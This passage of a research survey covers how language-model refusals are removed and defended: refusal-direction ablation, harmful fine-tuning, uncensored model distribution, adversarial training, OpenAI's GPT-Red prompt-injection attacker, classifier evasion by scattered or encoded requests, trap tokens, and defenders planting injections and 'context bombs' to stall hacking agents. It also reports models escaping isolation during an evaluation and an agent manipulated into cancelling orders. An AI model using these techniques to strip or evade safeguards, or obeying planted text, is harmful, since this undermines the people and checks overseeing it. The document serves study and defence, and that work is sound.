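Later work has challenged the claim that a single direction governs refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of by comparing averages. Adding a direction had to make refusal more likely, and removing it had to stop refusals without changing answers to harmless requests.

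Many different directions passed, and they form what Wollschläger and colleagues call a concept cone. A two-dimensional cone contains every sum λ₁*b*₁ + λ₂*b*₂ of two perpendicular vectors *b*₁ and *b*₂ in which neither λ is negative. These sums fill a quarter of a plane, and in a refusal cone every direction controls refusal. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest directions in a cone became much less effective as the researchers added dimensions, though larger Qwen models seemed to support larger cones.

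These directions might all have worked through one mechanism. Perpendicular vectors don't interfere with each other at a single point in the model, but later layers can mix them. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one direction, a second, perpendicular direction also weakened in later layers. They therefore used a stricter test, which counts two directions as independent only if removing either one doesn't change the other's strength at any layer.

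Wollschläger and colleagues still found several directions that passed. Each time they removed more of these together from Gemma 2 2B, the attack success rate rose, and with four or more it exceeded the rate for the original difference-of-averages direction. This is good evidence for more than one mechanism, since removing the same mechanism twice should add nothing. However, they optimised every direction towards the same target answers, which they had produced with the original direction, and this may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms. The models were also fairly small, with up to 14 billion parameters.

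Arditi and colleagues' practical result still holds, because removing one well-chosen direction disables most refusals. But a developer can't protect a model by guarding that direction alone. The newer method also causes less damage, reducing the loss of accuracy on TruthfulQA by 40% on average.

### Removal by further training

Fine-tuning is the older method. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. The model then followed nearly any harmful instruction, including kinds that weren't in the examples. Developers use thousands or even millions of examples to teach a model safe behaviour. That ten examples could largely undo this makes more sense if refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of an answer, because the new training then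 has little to change.

Screening the training data for harmful content would not have stopped Qi and colleagues. Their second set of ten examples contained nothing explicitly harmful but taught the model to put obedience first, and this also removed its safeguards. Ordinary datasets meant only to make a model more useful weakened refusal too, though less. Qi and colleagues reported the results to OpenAI before publishing them. GPT-3.5 Turbo is long out of date, and their experiments don't show how well today's fine-tuning services screen their customers.

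By February 2026, researchers at Microsoft needed only one prompt and no example answer to remove a model's refusals. In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) took a reinforcement learning method that developers commonly use to make models better behaved and reversed what it rewards. The model writes several answers to a harmful request, a second model scores them, and training makes the more compliant answers more likely. The prompt asked for an alarming fake news article and mentioned no violence or crime, but the trained models also became more willing to help with many unrelated kinds of harm.

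Russinovich and colleagues tested 15 models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They multiplied each model's attack success rate by the share of its original ability that it kept, so that a method couldn't score well if it badly damaged the model's abilities. The average score was 81% for training on a full set of harmful prompts, 79% for training on the single prompt, 69% for removing the refusal direction, and 58% for TwinBreak, which deletes parameters linked to safety.

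The advantage over removing the refusal direction is less consistent than these averages suggest. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, the attack success rates on five sets of harmful requests were:

| Set of requests | Original model | Refusal direction removed | Trained on one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry-Bench | 13% | 70% | 93% |
| StrongREJECT | 0% | 18% | 46% |
| AdvBench | 0% | 98% | 94% |
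| HarmBench | 0% | 98% | 96% |
| JailbreakBench | 0% | 96% | 91% |

The older method did slightly better on three of the five tests. It did much worse on StrongREJECT, where specific and convincing answers score higher, so perhaps the model had stopped refusing without becoming very helpful. The comparison also used altered copies that others had already published, so a more careful removal of the direction might have done better.

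In its own account of the research, Microsoft (2026) says that current alignment methods meaningfully reduce harmful output in many deployments, and that it isn't arguing they are ineffective. It advises teams that fine-tune a model to retest its safety as well as its abilities.

### Altered models in circulation

Most people who want a model without refusals can download one that someone else has made. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, identified 11,598 such models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. The number of new ones rose from 42 to 872 between April 2023 and March 2025. Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of them as violating its content policy. The models averaged 15,461 downloads each, although a few very popular ones could account for much of that.

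10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 repackaged copies from January 2024 to early March 2026. Other people had compressed most of the copies to run on ordinary computers. In late 2025, an automated tool appeared that reduced the procedure to one command. People published about 89 new altered models a month before then and about 338 a month afterwards, roughly half of which were made with the tool.

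Hugging Face can't undo this by deleting the originals, because other accounts and sites hold copies. One account had published 936 repackaged models before its profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face. According to 10a Labs, copies still circulate. Three accounts made 52% of all the repackaged copies, so acting against repackagers would affect more of the supply than pursuing the thousand or so people who alter models.

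10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend altered models. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious, for purposes such as hacking and fraud, and the other 75% as ambiguous. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37%, and nine applications were dedicated malware generators. The number of new applications began to rise in mid-2025, several months before the automated tool appeared. 10a Labs links the increase to a service that made altered models easy to install, which suggests that a shortage of such models had not been limiting developers.

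These counts are approximate. 10a Labs had a language model classify everything in a single pass, and no person checked the results. It also counted entries on the site rather than distinct models. Its totals can't be combined with Lin and colleagues' because the two studies searched in different ways over overlapping periods. The label "uncensored" is imprecise too. 10a Labs cites Sokhansanj's study of 8,608 such models, which found that they complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, so they still refused many.

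### Making refusal hard to remove

Developers could avoid much of this if they could release models whose refusals survive tampering. The usual approach is to simulate attacks during training so that the finished model resists real ones. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) presented one such method, TAR, as the first to withstand the attacks they tried. They concluded that progress on the problem was tractable.

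Independent tests have been much less encouraging. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defences, one of which strengthens refusal by removing it during training. For each pair of model and attack, they tried 40 variations and kept the most damaging one that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than a tenth. They then used StrongREJECT to rate the model's answers to harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1.

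Every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. Without the limit on lost ability, the most harmful-looking version of Qwen3-8B scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%, which would have made it a poor assistant even for harmful purposes.

TAR reduced the worst score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, but the defended model got about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended one. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, and some from answers in the wrong format. A developer is unlikely to accept such a loss for a modest reduction in harm.

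Hossain and colleagues then themselves applied seven defences to three models. Four left the average score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended score on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others destroyed most of the Llama models' abilities without stopping the attacks. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

The defences did better against weaker attacks. Hossain and colleagues shortened the attacker's training, made only 2% of its data harmful, and then tuned two defences against this attack. One of them, Booster, cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, neither defence brought any model below 0.82. Such training might help a company that fine-tunes a model on data containing a few bad examples, but it won't stop an attacker who has the weights, because they can choose the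 data and train as long as necessary.

This helps explain why the defences looked stronger when their inventors tested them. A developer must choose a defence before release, while an attacker can try many variations afterwards. Tests with a few fixed attacks don't account for that advantage. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, who found that papers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best ones last for several hundred steps.

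Most of the models in these tests had 8 billion parameters or fewer. In a preliminary trial with one kind of fine-tuning, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 after the attack, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version, so its larger size did not protect it. Hossain and colleagues also looked only at defences that try to preserve refusal. Filtering the pretraining data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, has held up for longer, but it covers only the subjects a developer leaves out. It also can't protect models that are already public.

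## Using jailbreaks to test and train one's own model

A developer that keeps its weights private is largely safe from retraining attacks, unless someone steals the weights. It still has to stop harmful prompts, but it can look for them before attackers do and train its model on the ones it finds, which is called adversarial training.

### Training against the worst input

Ordinary refusal training uses a fixed collection of harmful requests. Adversarial training adds an opponent that keeps looking for whatever the model currently handles worst. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, present this as a two-sided problem. Written in terms of harm, it is

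min over θ of the average over *x* of [ max over *a* in *A* of *H*(θ, *a*(*x*)) ].

Here θ stands for the model's weights, *x* for a harmful request, *A* for the changes an attacker may make to it, and *H* for how harmful the model's answer is. The attacker chooses the change *a* from *A* that makes *H* largest. Training then adjusts θ to make that largest value as small as possible.

Suppose the library assistant gives away the ending in 80% of cases when a reader asks it to gossip, and in 30% when the request is in Welsh. The attacker chooses gossip, and training cuts that figure to 10%. Welsh is now the weakest point, so the next round concentrates on it. If the attacker never tries ciphers, the training gives no assurance that the assistant will resist them. The attacker also has to search again as the model changes, which can take far more computation than the training itself.

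### An attacker that trains alongside the model

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a language model to attack other models, mainly by prompt injection. The training started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models.

GPT-Red learns by self-play, with attacker and defender training together. Each round starts with an ordinary task for the defender, such as searching the web or editing code. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as making the defender send private data to an outside address. It may write in only one place, such as a single search result or email. It can test drafts on the defender and revise them based on the results. The defender then encounters the final version partway through its task.

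GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender carries out the attack's goal. The defender earns a reward if it ignores the attack and completes the original task, so refusing the task earns it nothing. For jailbreaks, a rubric scores how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. GPT-Red is trained to raise this score and the defender to lower it.

An attacker trained this way will learn to make invalid attacks if they earn reward, for instance by changing parts of the task that no outsider could reach. Programs and language models therefore check every attack against the rules, and invalid attacks earn nothing. Wallace and colleagues added two filters for jailbreaks. One rejects prompts that already contain the forbidden material and only ask the model to translate or reformat it, since the attacker would learn nothing new from the answer. The other rejects prompts that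 don't resemble a plausible conversation with a user.

In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow style of attack. Wallace and colleagues then trained it against many defenders at once, which pushed it to look for each one's particular weaknesses.

GPT-Red became a very effective attacker. OpenAI's post *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that it succeeded in 84% of scenarios from a public competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target, while human red-teamers succeeded in 13%. Some of this advantage comes from testing drafts on the target. GPT-5.5, without GPT-Red's training, roughly matched the humans when limited to a single attack, and did considerably better once it could test its drafts. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to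 $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to help train GPT-5.6, its newest model in July 2026. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the attack is part of the conversation rather than hidden in a document. One kind of attack, which disguises planted text as the model's own reasoning, worked about 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but about 4% of the time on GPT-5.6.

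The model did less well on harder tests. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept some datasets, and all agentic coding tasks, out of the training. On these tests, the model resisted more than half of the attacks, and 89% at best. These results are probably a better guide than the 0.05% figure to how it would cope with an unfamiliar attacker, although real products have further safeguards that the tests left out. OpenAI also reports that the training didn't reduce the model's general abilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests. No outside group has a copy of GPT-Red to check these results.

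The published gains in robustness are all against prompt injection. GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, multi-turn attacks and image-based attacks, so it is less clear how much self-play improves refusal.

OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally and keeps it separate from the models it deploys, so that attackers can't use the abilities GPT-Red gained in training. OpenAI published a general account of the method and a selection of sample attacks. For several of these, it showed the attack working on an earlier model and failing on GPT-5.6. It left out the model's reply to one sample, a jailbreak seeking help with a chemical weapon.

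### Learning to refuse without the refusal direction

Yu and colleagues avoid the compute-intensive search by imitating its effect inside the model. They first ran four kinds of attack, including automated search and handwritten prompts, on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Successful attacks shifted the activations for harmful requests roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When they restored the refusal signal to its normal level, the attacks largely stopped working. Arditi and colleagues had seen the same effect with only one string on one small model, so this evidence is much broader.

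If attacks work by suppressing the refusal direction, a developer can suppress it directly and train the model to refuse anyway. Yu and colleagues subtract the direction from the model's activations for some harmful requests and train the model to refuse in that state. They recalculate the direction every few training steps because the model keeps changing. They leave the activations unchanged for the other harmful requests, and include harmless requests with helpful answers so that the model stays useful. The model can no longer rely on its most obvious signal of harm, so it has to learn to use others. After training, the model runs without the subtraction.

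The table gives attack success rates on 400 harmful requests, averaged over three automated judges.

| Model | Direction deleted: before training | After | Automated search: before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53% | 10% | 27% | 13% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 21% | 64% | 17% |
| Gemma-7B | 93% | 19% | 61% | 12% |

The improvement for Llama-3-8B came from suppressing the direction, not just from the extra examples, since ordinary refusal training on the same examples left attack success rates at 51% and 28%. Scores on MMLU changed by less than a point for all three models. The method also needed about 1,700 times fewer passes through the model than one that runs an automated prompt search during training.

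Yu and colleagues also claim that deleting the refusal direction approximates the most damaging possible change to the activations. Their evidence for this is weaker, because they compared the direction with 99 random ones, and a random direction is unlikely to affect refusal much.

Some attacks still worked after the training, often by getting the model to use Italian or slang. Yu and colleagues suggest this happened because they calculated the direction from ordinary English instructions. Wollschläger and colleagues found several independent refusal directions, so a model trained to manage without one may come to depend on others that an attacker can also find. The defence also doesn't protect against retraining. Hossain and colleagues attacked a model with this kind of defence in this way, and it gave harmful answers much as the other models did.

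This defence depends more directly on weakening refusal than any other discussed here, but it weakens refusal only during training. The trained model is harder to jailbreak.

### Classifiers trained on invented attacks

Developers also need attacks to train a safeguard classifier on, and would rather not wait for real ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic generates its own. Anthropic starts with a constitution, a plain-language list of what the classifier should allow and block. For example, it allows explanations of school chemistry but not help with obtaining restricted chemicals.

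A helpful-only model, trained to be helpful but not to refuse, then writes requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers translate and reword this material and apply known jailbreaks to it. They also describe jailbreak techniques to the helpful-only model and ask it to invent new attacks. They use this data to train one classifier to read prompts and another to read answers. The answer classifier estimates at every token whether the complete answer will be harmful, and can stop the model partway through.

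An early version was very hard to break but impractical to use. An estimated 183 active participants spent about 4,720 hours attacking it, for bounties of up to $15,000. They were looking for one jailbreak that would make it answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, each in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and nobody found one. But this version would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai.

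The most successful attempts mostly exploited the scoring. Some participants reworded a harmful question until it sounded innocent and earned points for a general answer. Others got very long answers that touched on enough of the expected topics to score well.

A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, was practical. It blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds not included in its training, in line with the figures Kumari gives. It increased refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The human red-teamers did not attack this version, so their 4,720 hours of testing are not evidence that a system with so few refusals can withstand determined attackers.

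Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps. Suppose an attacker needs detailed answers at ten steps and has a 60% chance of getting one at each, which is about the best participant's rate. The chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The paper's own model is less strict because it gives some credit for partial answers. Both calculations assume that the steps are independent, and an attacker who can keep retrying a failed step would do better.

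A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two ways around the original design. Attackers could scatter pieces of a request through a longer text and have the model reassemble them. They could also have the model answer in a code that made sense only alongside the prompt. If a reader asks the library assistant to refer to each character as a flower, the answer "It was the tulip" looks harmless to a classifier that checks only the answer. Such attacks also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under another.

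Cunningham and colleagues therefore use a classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. This costs half as much again as the original pair of classifiers, so they put a cheaper check in front of it. In the final design, this check is a probe of the kind Kwon used. At each token it calculates

*z* = *w* · *x* + *b*,

where *x* is the guarded model's activations and *w* and *b* are values learned in training. The model has already computed *x*, so the probe costs almost nothing to run. The system averages *z* over recent tokens so that one odd token can't trigger it. If the average is high enough, the full classifier reads the exchange and the system combines both scores. About 5.5% of traffic gets that far.

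The table compares four designs. A jailbreak is high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | Cost (original = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair, for prompts and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
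| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large and well supported. The gain in robustness is less certain, because a single jailbreak in 198,000 attempts could easily have been none or three by chance, and because Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and the bounties between some of the tests. They compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 version's 0.38%, but most of that improvement came from something other than the new design, since their own rebuilt version of the original design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

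No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage classifier design, but experts outside the programme found some, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### Steering the attacker's search

In *Snare* (2026), Du, Fang and colleagues change what an automated search for adversarial strings finds, rather than trying to block the search. They choose a hundred rare tokens as traps and train the model so that these look like promising choices to the search program.

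Many such programs stop when the model's answer no longer contains a refusal phrase. When a trap token is present, the defended model tends to give an answer that is harmless but doesn't refuse, so the program stops too early. With one search method, at least 96% of the apparent successes were false. If a string does work, it may still contain trap tokens that identify it. The traceability score of a prompt *P* is

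Φ(*P*) = number of trap tokens in *P* ÷ number of tokens in *P*.

Du and colleagues tested five search methods on three open models, with 100 harmful requests each. They report that Snare cut the attack success rate from 53% to 1%, but they count only jailbreaks they could not trace. 124 jailbreaks succeeded, and they traced 109 of them. The attack success rate by the usual definition, which includes traced jailbreaks, was about 8%, which is still a large reduction. The tracing result is weaker than it looks, because 91 of the 109 traced jailbreaks came from a single search method. They traced 18 of the 33 jailbreaks from the other four methods.

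A trace is useful only if someone can check the prompt for it. The operator of a hosted model can do this, but nobody will when an attacker runs the model privately. The check may also flag harmless prompts, since Du and colleagues set a threshold that up to a fifth of ordinary text could exceed. The check doesn't apply to jailbreaks that people write by hand.

Snare can also make an attack on a different model more effective. Strings found on the undefended Qwen model worked on 25% of requests to another open model, Yi-1.5-9B, while those found on the defended Qwen model worked on 51%, although they carried traces. The opposite happened with Llama, where strings found on the defended model worked less often on Yi than those found on the undefended one.

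### Testing models without refusals

Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to measure what a well-resourced attacker could make the models do. The copy did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. In biology, it was at most slightly better than other open models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

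This test removes the model's refusals and also teaches it more about the dangerous subject. The resulting copy is more hazardous than one with only its refusals removed, but it gives a better estimate of the worst case. The estimate can become outdated as attackers get better training methods, and the developer can't withdraw weights it has already released.

The test itself can cause harm. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models running with reduced safeguards in its July 2026 cybersecurity evaluations got past the controls isolating them and compromised Hugging Face's systems.

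Auditors also use jailbreaks to find out what a model conceals. To study this, researchers train a model to keep a secret, such as a fact about its user or an unusual goal, and ask others to discover it. In experiments published in 2025, prefilling the model's answer was among the more effective techniques. Auditors who could examine the weights and training data did better than those who could only send prompts. However, a model might conceal something differently if nobody had trained it to.

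### What each defence leaves behind

Most of these defences produce something that an attacker might want. The table lists the main products, published or not.

| Defence | What it leaves behind | What would help an attacker most |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red | An attacker model, its attacks, a more resistant model, a published method | The attacker model |
| Refusal-feature adversarial training | A more resistant model, a published method | Very little |
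| Constitutional Classifiers | A helpful-only model, invented attacks, harmful answers, classifiers, a partly published method | The helpful-only model and the harmful answers |
| Snare | A defended model, a list of trap tokens, a published method | The list, for avoiding traces |
| Worst-case fine-tuning | Altered weights, specialist training data, a published method | The weights and the data |
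| Audits | Models with artificial secrets, published ways of drawing them out | The techniques, where they are new |

A leaked helpful-only model would be dangerous if it were highly capable, but its lack of refusals would add little to the harm. Anyone able to steal it could probably steal the ordinary weights too, and remove the refusals for a few dollars. A copy trained for the worst case could add more to the harm, because its developer has also supplied data and expertise that a thief might lack.

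GPT-Red would also help an attacker, because it doesn't need the target's weights and could supply working attacks to someone who can't write them. OpenAI has made it less useful to attackers targeting GPT-5.6 by training that model to resist it, but other developers can't do the same without access to GPT-Red or its attacks. The attacks would become less useful as developers trained their models to resist them, except against open-weight models that nobody updates.

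The classifiers' training data contains harmful answers as well as prompts. Some of the answers are probably wrong, since a language model wrote them, but others may contain the information that the classifiers are meant to block. A copy of a classifier would also help an attacker, who could test prompts against it privately and send only those that passed. A list of Snare's traps would be less valuable. Du and colleagues gave the full list to a simulated attacker, which avoided every trap but still failed on all 25 requests they tried. The test was small, though, and the same kind of attack had succeeded on only 16% of requests without the defence.

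The published methods differ in how much they would help an attacker. Refusal-feature adversarial training uses a technique for removing refusal that Arditi and colleagues had already published, and Yu and colleagues' addition makes a model harder to attack. They warn, however, that an operator could use their method to suppress any content the operator dislikes, harmful or not. The method behind GPT-Red could help someone build another attacker, but doing so at OpenAI's scale would take enormous computing power and a very capable starting model. Anthropic published its constitutions and the general design of its classifiers, but Sharma and colleagues left out some details to protect the system.

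## Using prompt attacks to stop hostile AI agents

When an AI agent breaks into a company's network, the company controls most of what the agent reads, even though it can't retrain the model behind the agent or put a classifier in front of it. The company has this control because the agent has to learn about the network from its files and replies. Researchers have used this to stall hostile agents, mislead them, make them refuse, and even take over the machines they run on.

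### How a target can influence its attacker

An attacking agent works in a loop. It plans a step, runs a command, reads the result and uses it to plan the next step. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, describe one turn of the loop roughly as

*A*(*goal*, *env*ₜ) → *a*ₜ → *env*ₜ₊₁.

At each step, the agent reads its environment and chooses an action, which changes the environment. The defender owns the environment, so it can plant text there. The text may lead the agent to choose a different action, even though the defender has not touched the agent's software, prompt or goal.

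Human intruders also read what their targets send back, and defenders have used decoys against them for decades. Language models are also prone to prompt injection, which Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, call an architectural flaw. They trace it to attention, the mechanism by which a model combines information from different tokens. Attention weighs tokens by their learned relevance, and its formula doesn't mark any of them as trusted. OpenAI nonetheless made GPT-5.6 much more resistant to injection by training it with GPT-Red. But even a model that never obeyed planted instructions would have to rely on some of what it read to attack an unfamiliar network.

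### Mantis

Mantis, a system built by Pasquini and colleagues, sets up decoy services beside the real ones. One is a file server that accepts logins without a password, and another is a web login page with an obvious, well-known flaw. Both resemble the targets in beginners' hacking exercises, which models have probably seen often in training, so agents tend to try them early.

Mantis sends its planted instruction only after the agent has got into a decoy, partly to check that the visitor is hostile. This check is weak for the decoy file server, since a harmless program might also log in where no password is needed. The delay also makes the instruction more effective, because Pasquini and colleagues found that agents were easier to steer once they had made some progress. They also found that presenting the instruction as the last step of the attack worked better than ordering the agent to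 ignore its earlier instructions. Formatting codes hide the instruction from people, so a human intruder sees an ordinary reply.

The defender can either stall the attacking agent or compromise the attacker's machine. To stall the agent, Mantis sends it into a fake file system. Whenever the agent opens a folder, the system creates more, with names that suggest backups or keys. No agent in the experiments left the file system. Each listing can contain thousands of folders, and the attacker has to pay for its model to process them all.

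Mantis strikes back by getting the agent to run a command that gives the defender control of the attacker's machine. Asking directly was unreliable because the models could recognise the command as malicious and refuse, so Pasquini and colleagues used an indirect instruction that hid the command from them.

Mantis was tested against three publicly available attack agents on three practice machines rated "very easy". Two of the agents ran on both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the third ran only on GPT-4o. Each combination had ten runs of up to 30 rounds. Without Mantis, the agents captured the secret file that proves a break-in in 60% to 100% of runs, depending on the combination. With Mantis, they captured it in less than 3% of runs, and Mantis struck back or stalled the agent as intended in about 95%. Striking back was slightly more reliable because it required the agent to make only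 one mistake, while stalling required keeping the agent trapped until its rounds ran out. Most of Mantis's failures began when an agent made errors in attacking the decoy web page, gave up and moved on to another service.

Easy machines make this a demanding test of Mantis, because an agent can win before it meets a decoy. Pasquini and colleagues also tried two harder machines, but the agent failed every time on those even without Mantis, so those results are weak evidence about the defence. The models date from 2024, and newer ones are better at both hacking and resisting injections.

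### False information

In *The Best Defense is a Good Offense*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2024) describe a broader set of 11 strategies and 28 techniques for stopping, detecting or delaying an agent. They planted text in 18 kinds of material that an intruder might read, such as web pages, configuration files and the output of scanning tools, which gave them more than 10,000 prompts. They tested these with the system prompts of four attack tools on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-4o judged whether each reply showed the intended effect.

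The best pairing of technique and location worked at least 90% of the time on every model, while the average across all pairings ranged from 55% to 77%. The techniques did much worse against HackingBuddyGPT, a simple tool whose model writes only the next command and no summary that planted text could corrupt. All these results come from single prompts and replies, so they don't show whether a hostile agent's attack would have failed.

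In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) reduced the collection to 15 techniques. They released a tool called CHeaT that plants them automatically, and tested it against complete attacks. Eleven of the techniques rely on false information. A defender can write in the logs that every known flaw has been fixed, or advertise an old software version with a famous flaw that the system doesn't have. In one experiment, the researchers hid 250 nested folders with promising names among ordinary ones, and over 20 trials the agent consistently followed them to the bottom. Another technique puts a fake password in a file, using unusual characters that a person and a model will copy differently. If someone then tries the model's version, the defender knows that an AI has read the file.

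Only one of the 15 techniques requires prompt injection. When the researchers added injection wording to the others, it usually made them less effective, because the model or its provider recognised an attempt at manipulation. False information may therefore remain useful for longer than planted instructions, which developers are training their models to ignore.

CHeaT's individual techniques had average success rates of 55% to 68% on the same four models. However, a false claim counted as a success if the agent copied it into its notes, whether or not the agent's attack then failed.

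The tests of complete attacks are better evidence. The researchers ran PentestGPT, an attack tool, with GPT-4o against 11 practice machines, three times with the defence and three times without. With ten pieces of planted text on each machine, the agent never broke in, so the paper reports a 100% success rate for the defence. But the agent also failed to break into four of the machines in all three runs without the defence, so the result is informative for only seven machines. It also covers only one tool and one model.

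### Context bombs

The 2024 paper and CHeaT both include a technique that makes the agent refuse. In one example, the defender adds a question about explosives to a server's login message, and the agent declines to continue. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues used such text defensively before Tracebit, which named it a "context bomb" in July 2026 and believed its own defensive use was the first. Tracebit did test newer models, and it found text that still works late in a long attack. It sells decoys and now offers context bombs as an option in them, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

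A context bomb can stop an agent by making the model refuse to continue, or by causing the company providing the model to detect the forbidden topic and cut off the request. Text on dangerous biology worked best against the leading Western models, and text on topics that are politically sensitive in China worked best against Chinese models run by Chinese providers. Tracebit mostly avoided text about hacking, because an agent that has reached the decoy has already shown it is willing to hack.

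Most text that causes a refusal in a short prompt doesn't cause one during an attack, when the agent has already read tens of thousands of other tokens. Tracebit therefore tried many candidate texts on agents doing routine jobs in a small simulated cloud account, and kept only the most effective for the full test.

The full test used an Amazon cloud account with about 300 resources and ten possible attack paths. Each agent started with a low-privilege login and instructions to act as a red-teamer, explore everything and do as much as possible without destroying anything. The test compared runs with no decoys to runs with one decoy password entry containing a context bomb. Over 152 runs, agents gained full administrator access in 57% of those without the decoy and 5% of those with it. The share in which they also planted a lasting way back in fell from 36% to 1%, and the share in which they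 completed any attack path from 91% to 15%.

Tracebit highlights different measures for different models, so the rows below are not all directly comparable.

| Model | Outcome | Without context bomb | With context bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Full administrator access | 93% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Any attack path | 90% | 0% |
| GLM 5.2 | Full administrator access | 64% | 6% |
| DeepSeek 4 Pro | Any attack path | 100% | 13% |
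| Kimi K2.6 | Any attack path | 80% | 22% |

Neither Opus nor Gemini, the most capable attackers without a context bomb, gained administrator access when one was present. Serious attacks require more exploration, so an agent attempting one is more likely to find the decoy. Agents sometimes completed a minor step before finding it, but they never completed an attack path without triggering its alarm. The alarm matters because attacks are fast. In Tracebit's earlier research, the best models took a critical action within 14 minutes on average, and ordinary decoys gave defenders about eight minutes' warning.

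The samples are small. If Tracebit divided its runs evenly, each model had about 15 in each condition, and no successes in 15 runs would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 18%. The test also had no condition with an ordinary decoy, which would have separated the effect of the text from that of the decoy. This omission is probably not a serious problem, because agents still reached an objective in 70 of 71 baseline runs in a later Tracebit study that included ordinary decoys.

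The results depend on how the attacker runs the model. Tracebit tested Opus under an exemption from Anthropic's cybersecurity restrictions, which evidently left the model's biology safeguards in place. For the Chinese models, at least some of the blocking came from the provider. Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, and an attacker who ran a copy privately would avoid the provider's checks.

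### Agents without refusals

Deceiving an agent, unlike using the original context bombs, doesn't depend on its refusals. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (October 2026) tested nine forms of deception on seven models in 773 runs. Tracebit now calls these deceptions context bombs too. The study excluded runs that ended in a refusal or a provider's block, so refusals can't explain the results.

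With all nine forms in place, the average number of objectives reached per run fell from 2.48 to 0.23. Used alone, a fake security report that labelled real targets as decoys cut the number of runs in which four of the models (Kimi, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-5.6 Cyber) reached an objective from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40. Some of the agents treated the report as true and left exploitable targets alone.

The strongest models were harder to fool. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra still reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs with every form of deception in place, compared with 3 of 10 for Opus and 2 of 10 for GLM. However, Astra's average run grew from 9 minutes to 81, and its average model bill rose from $5.55 to $21.77. The extra hour could give a security team time to respond, but the extra $16 won't deter a serious attacker. Tracebit says that stopping attackers matters more than costing them money, and it expects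 its findings to end up in models' training data.

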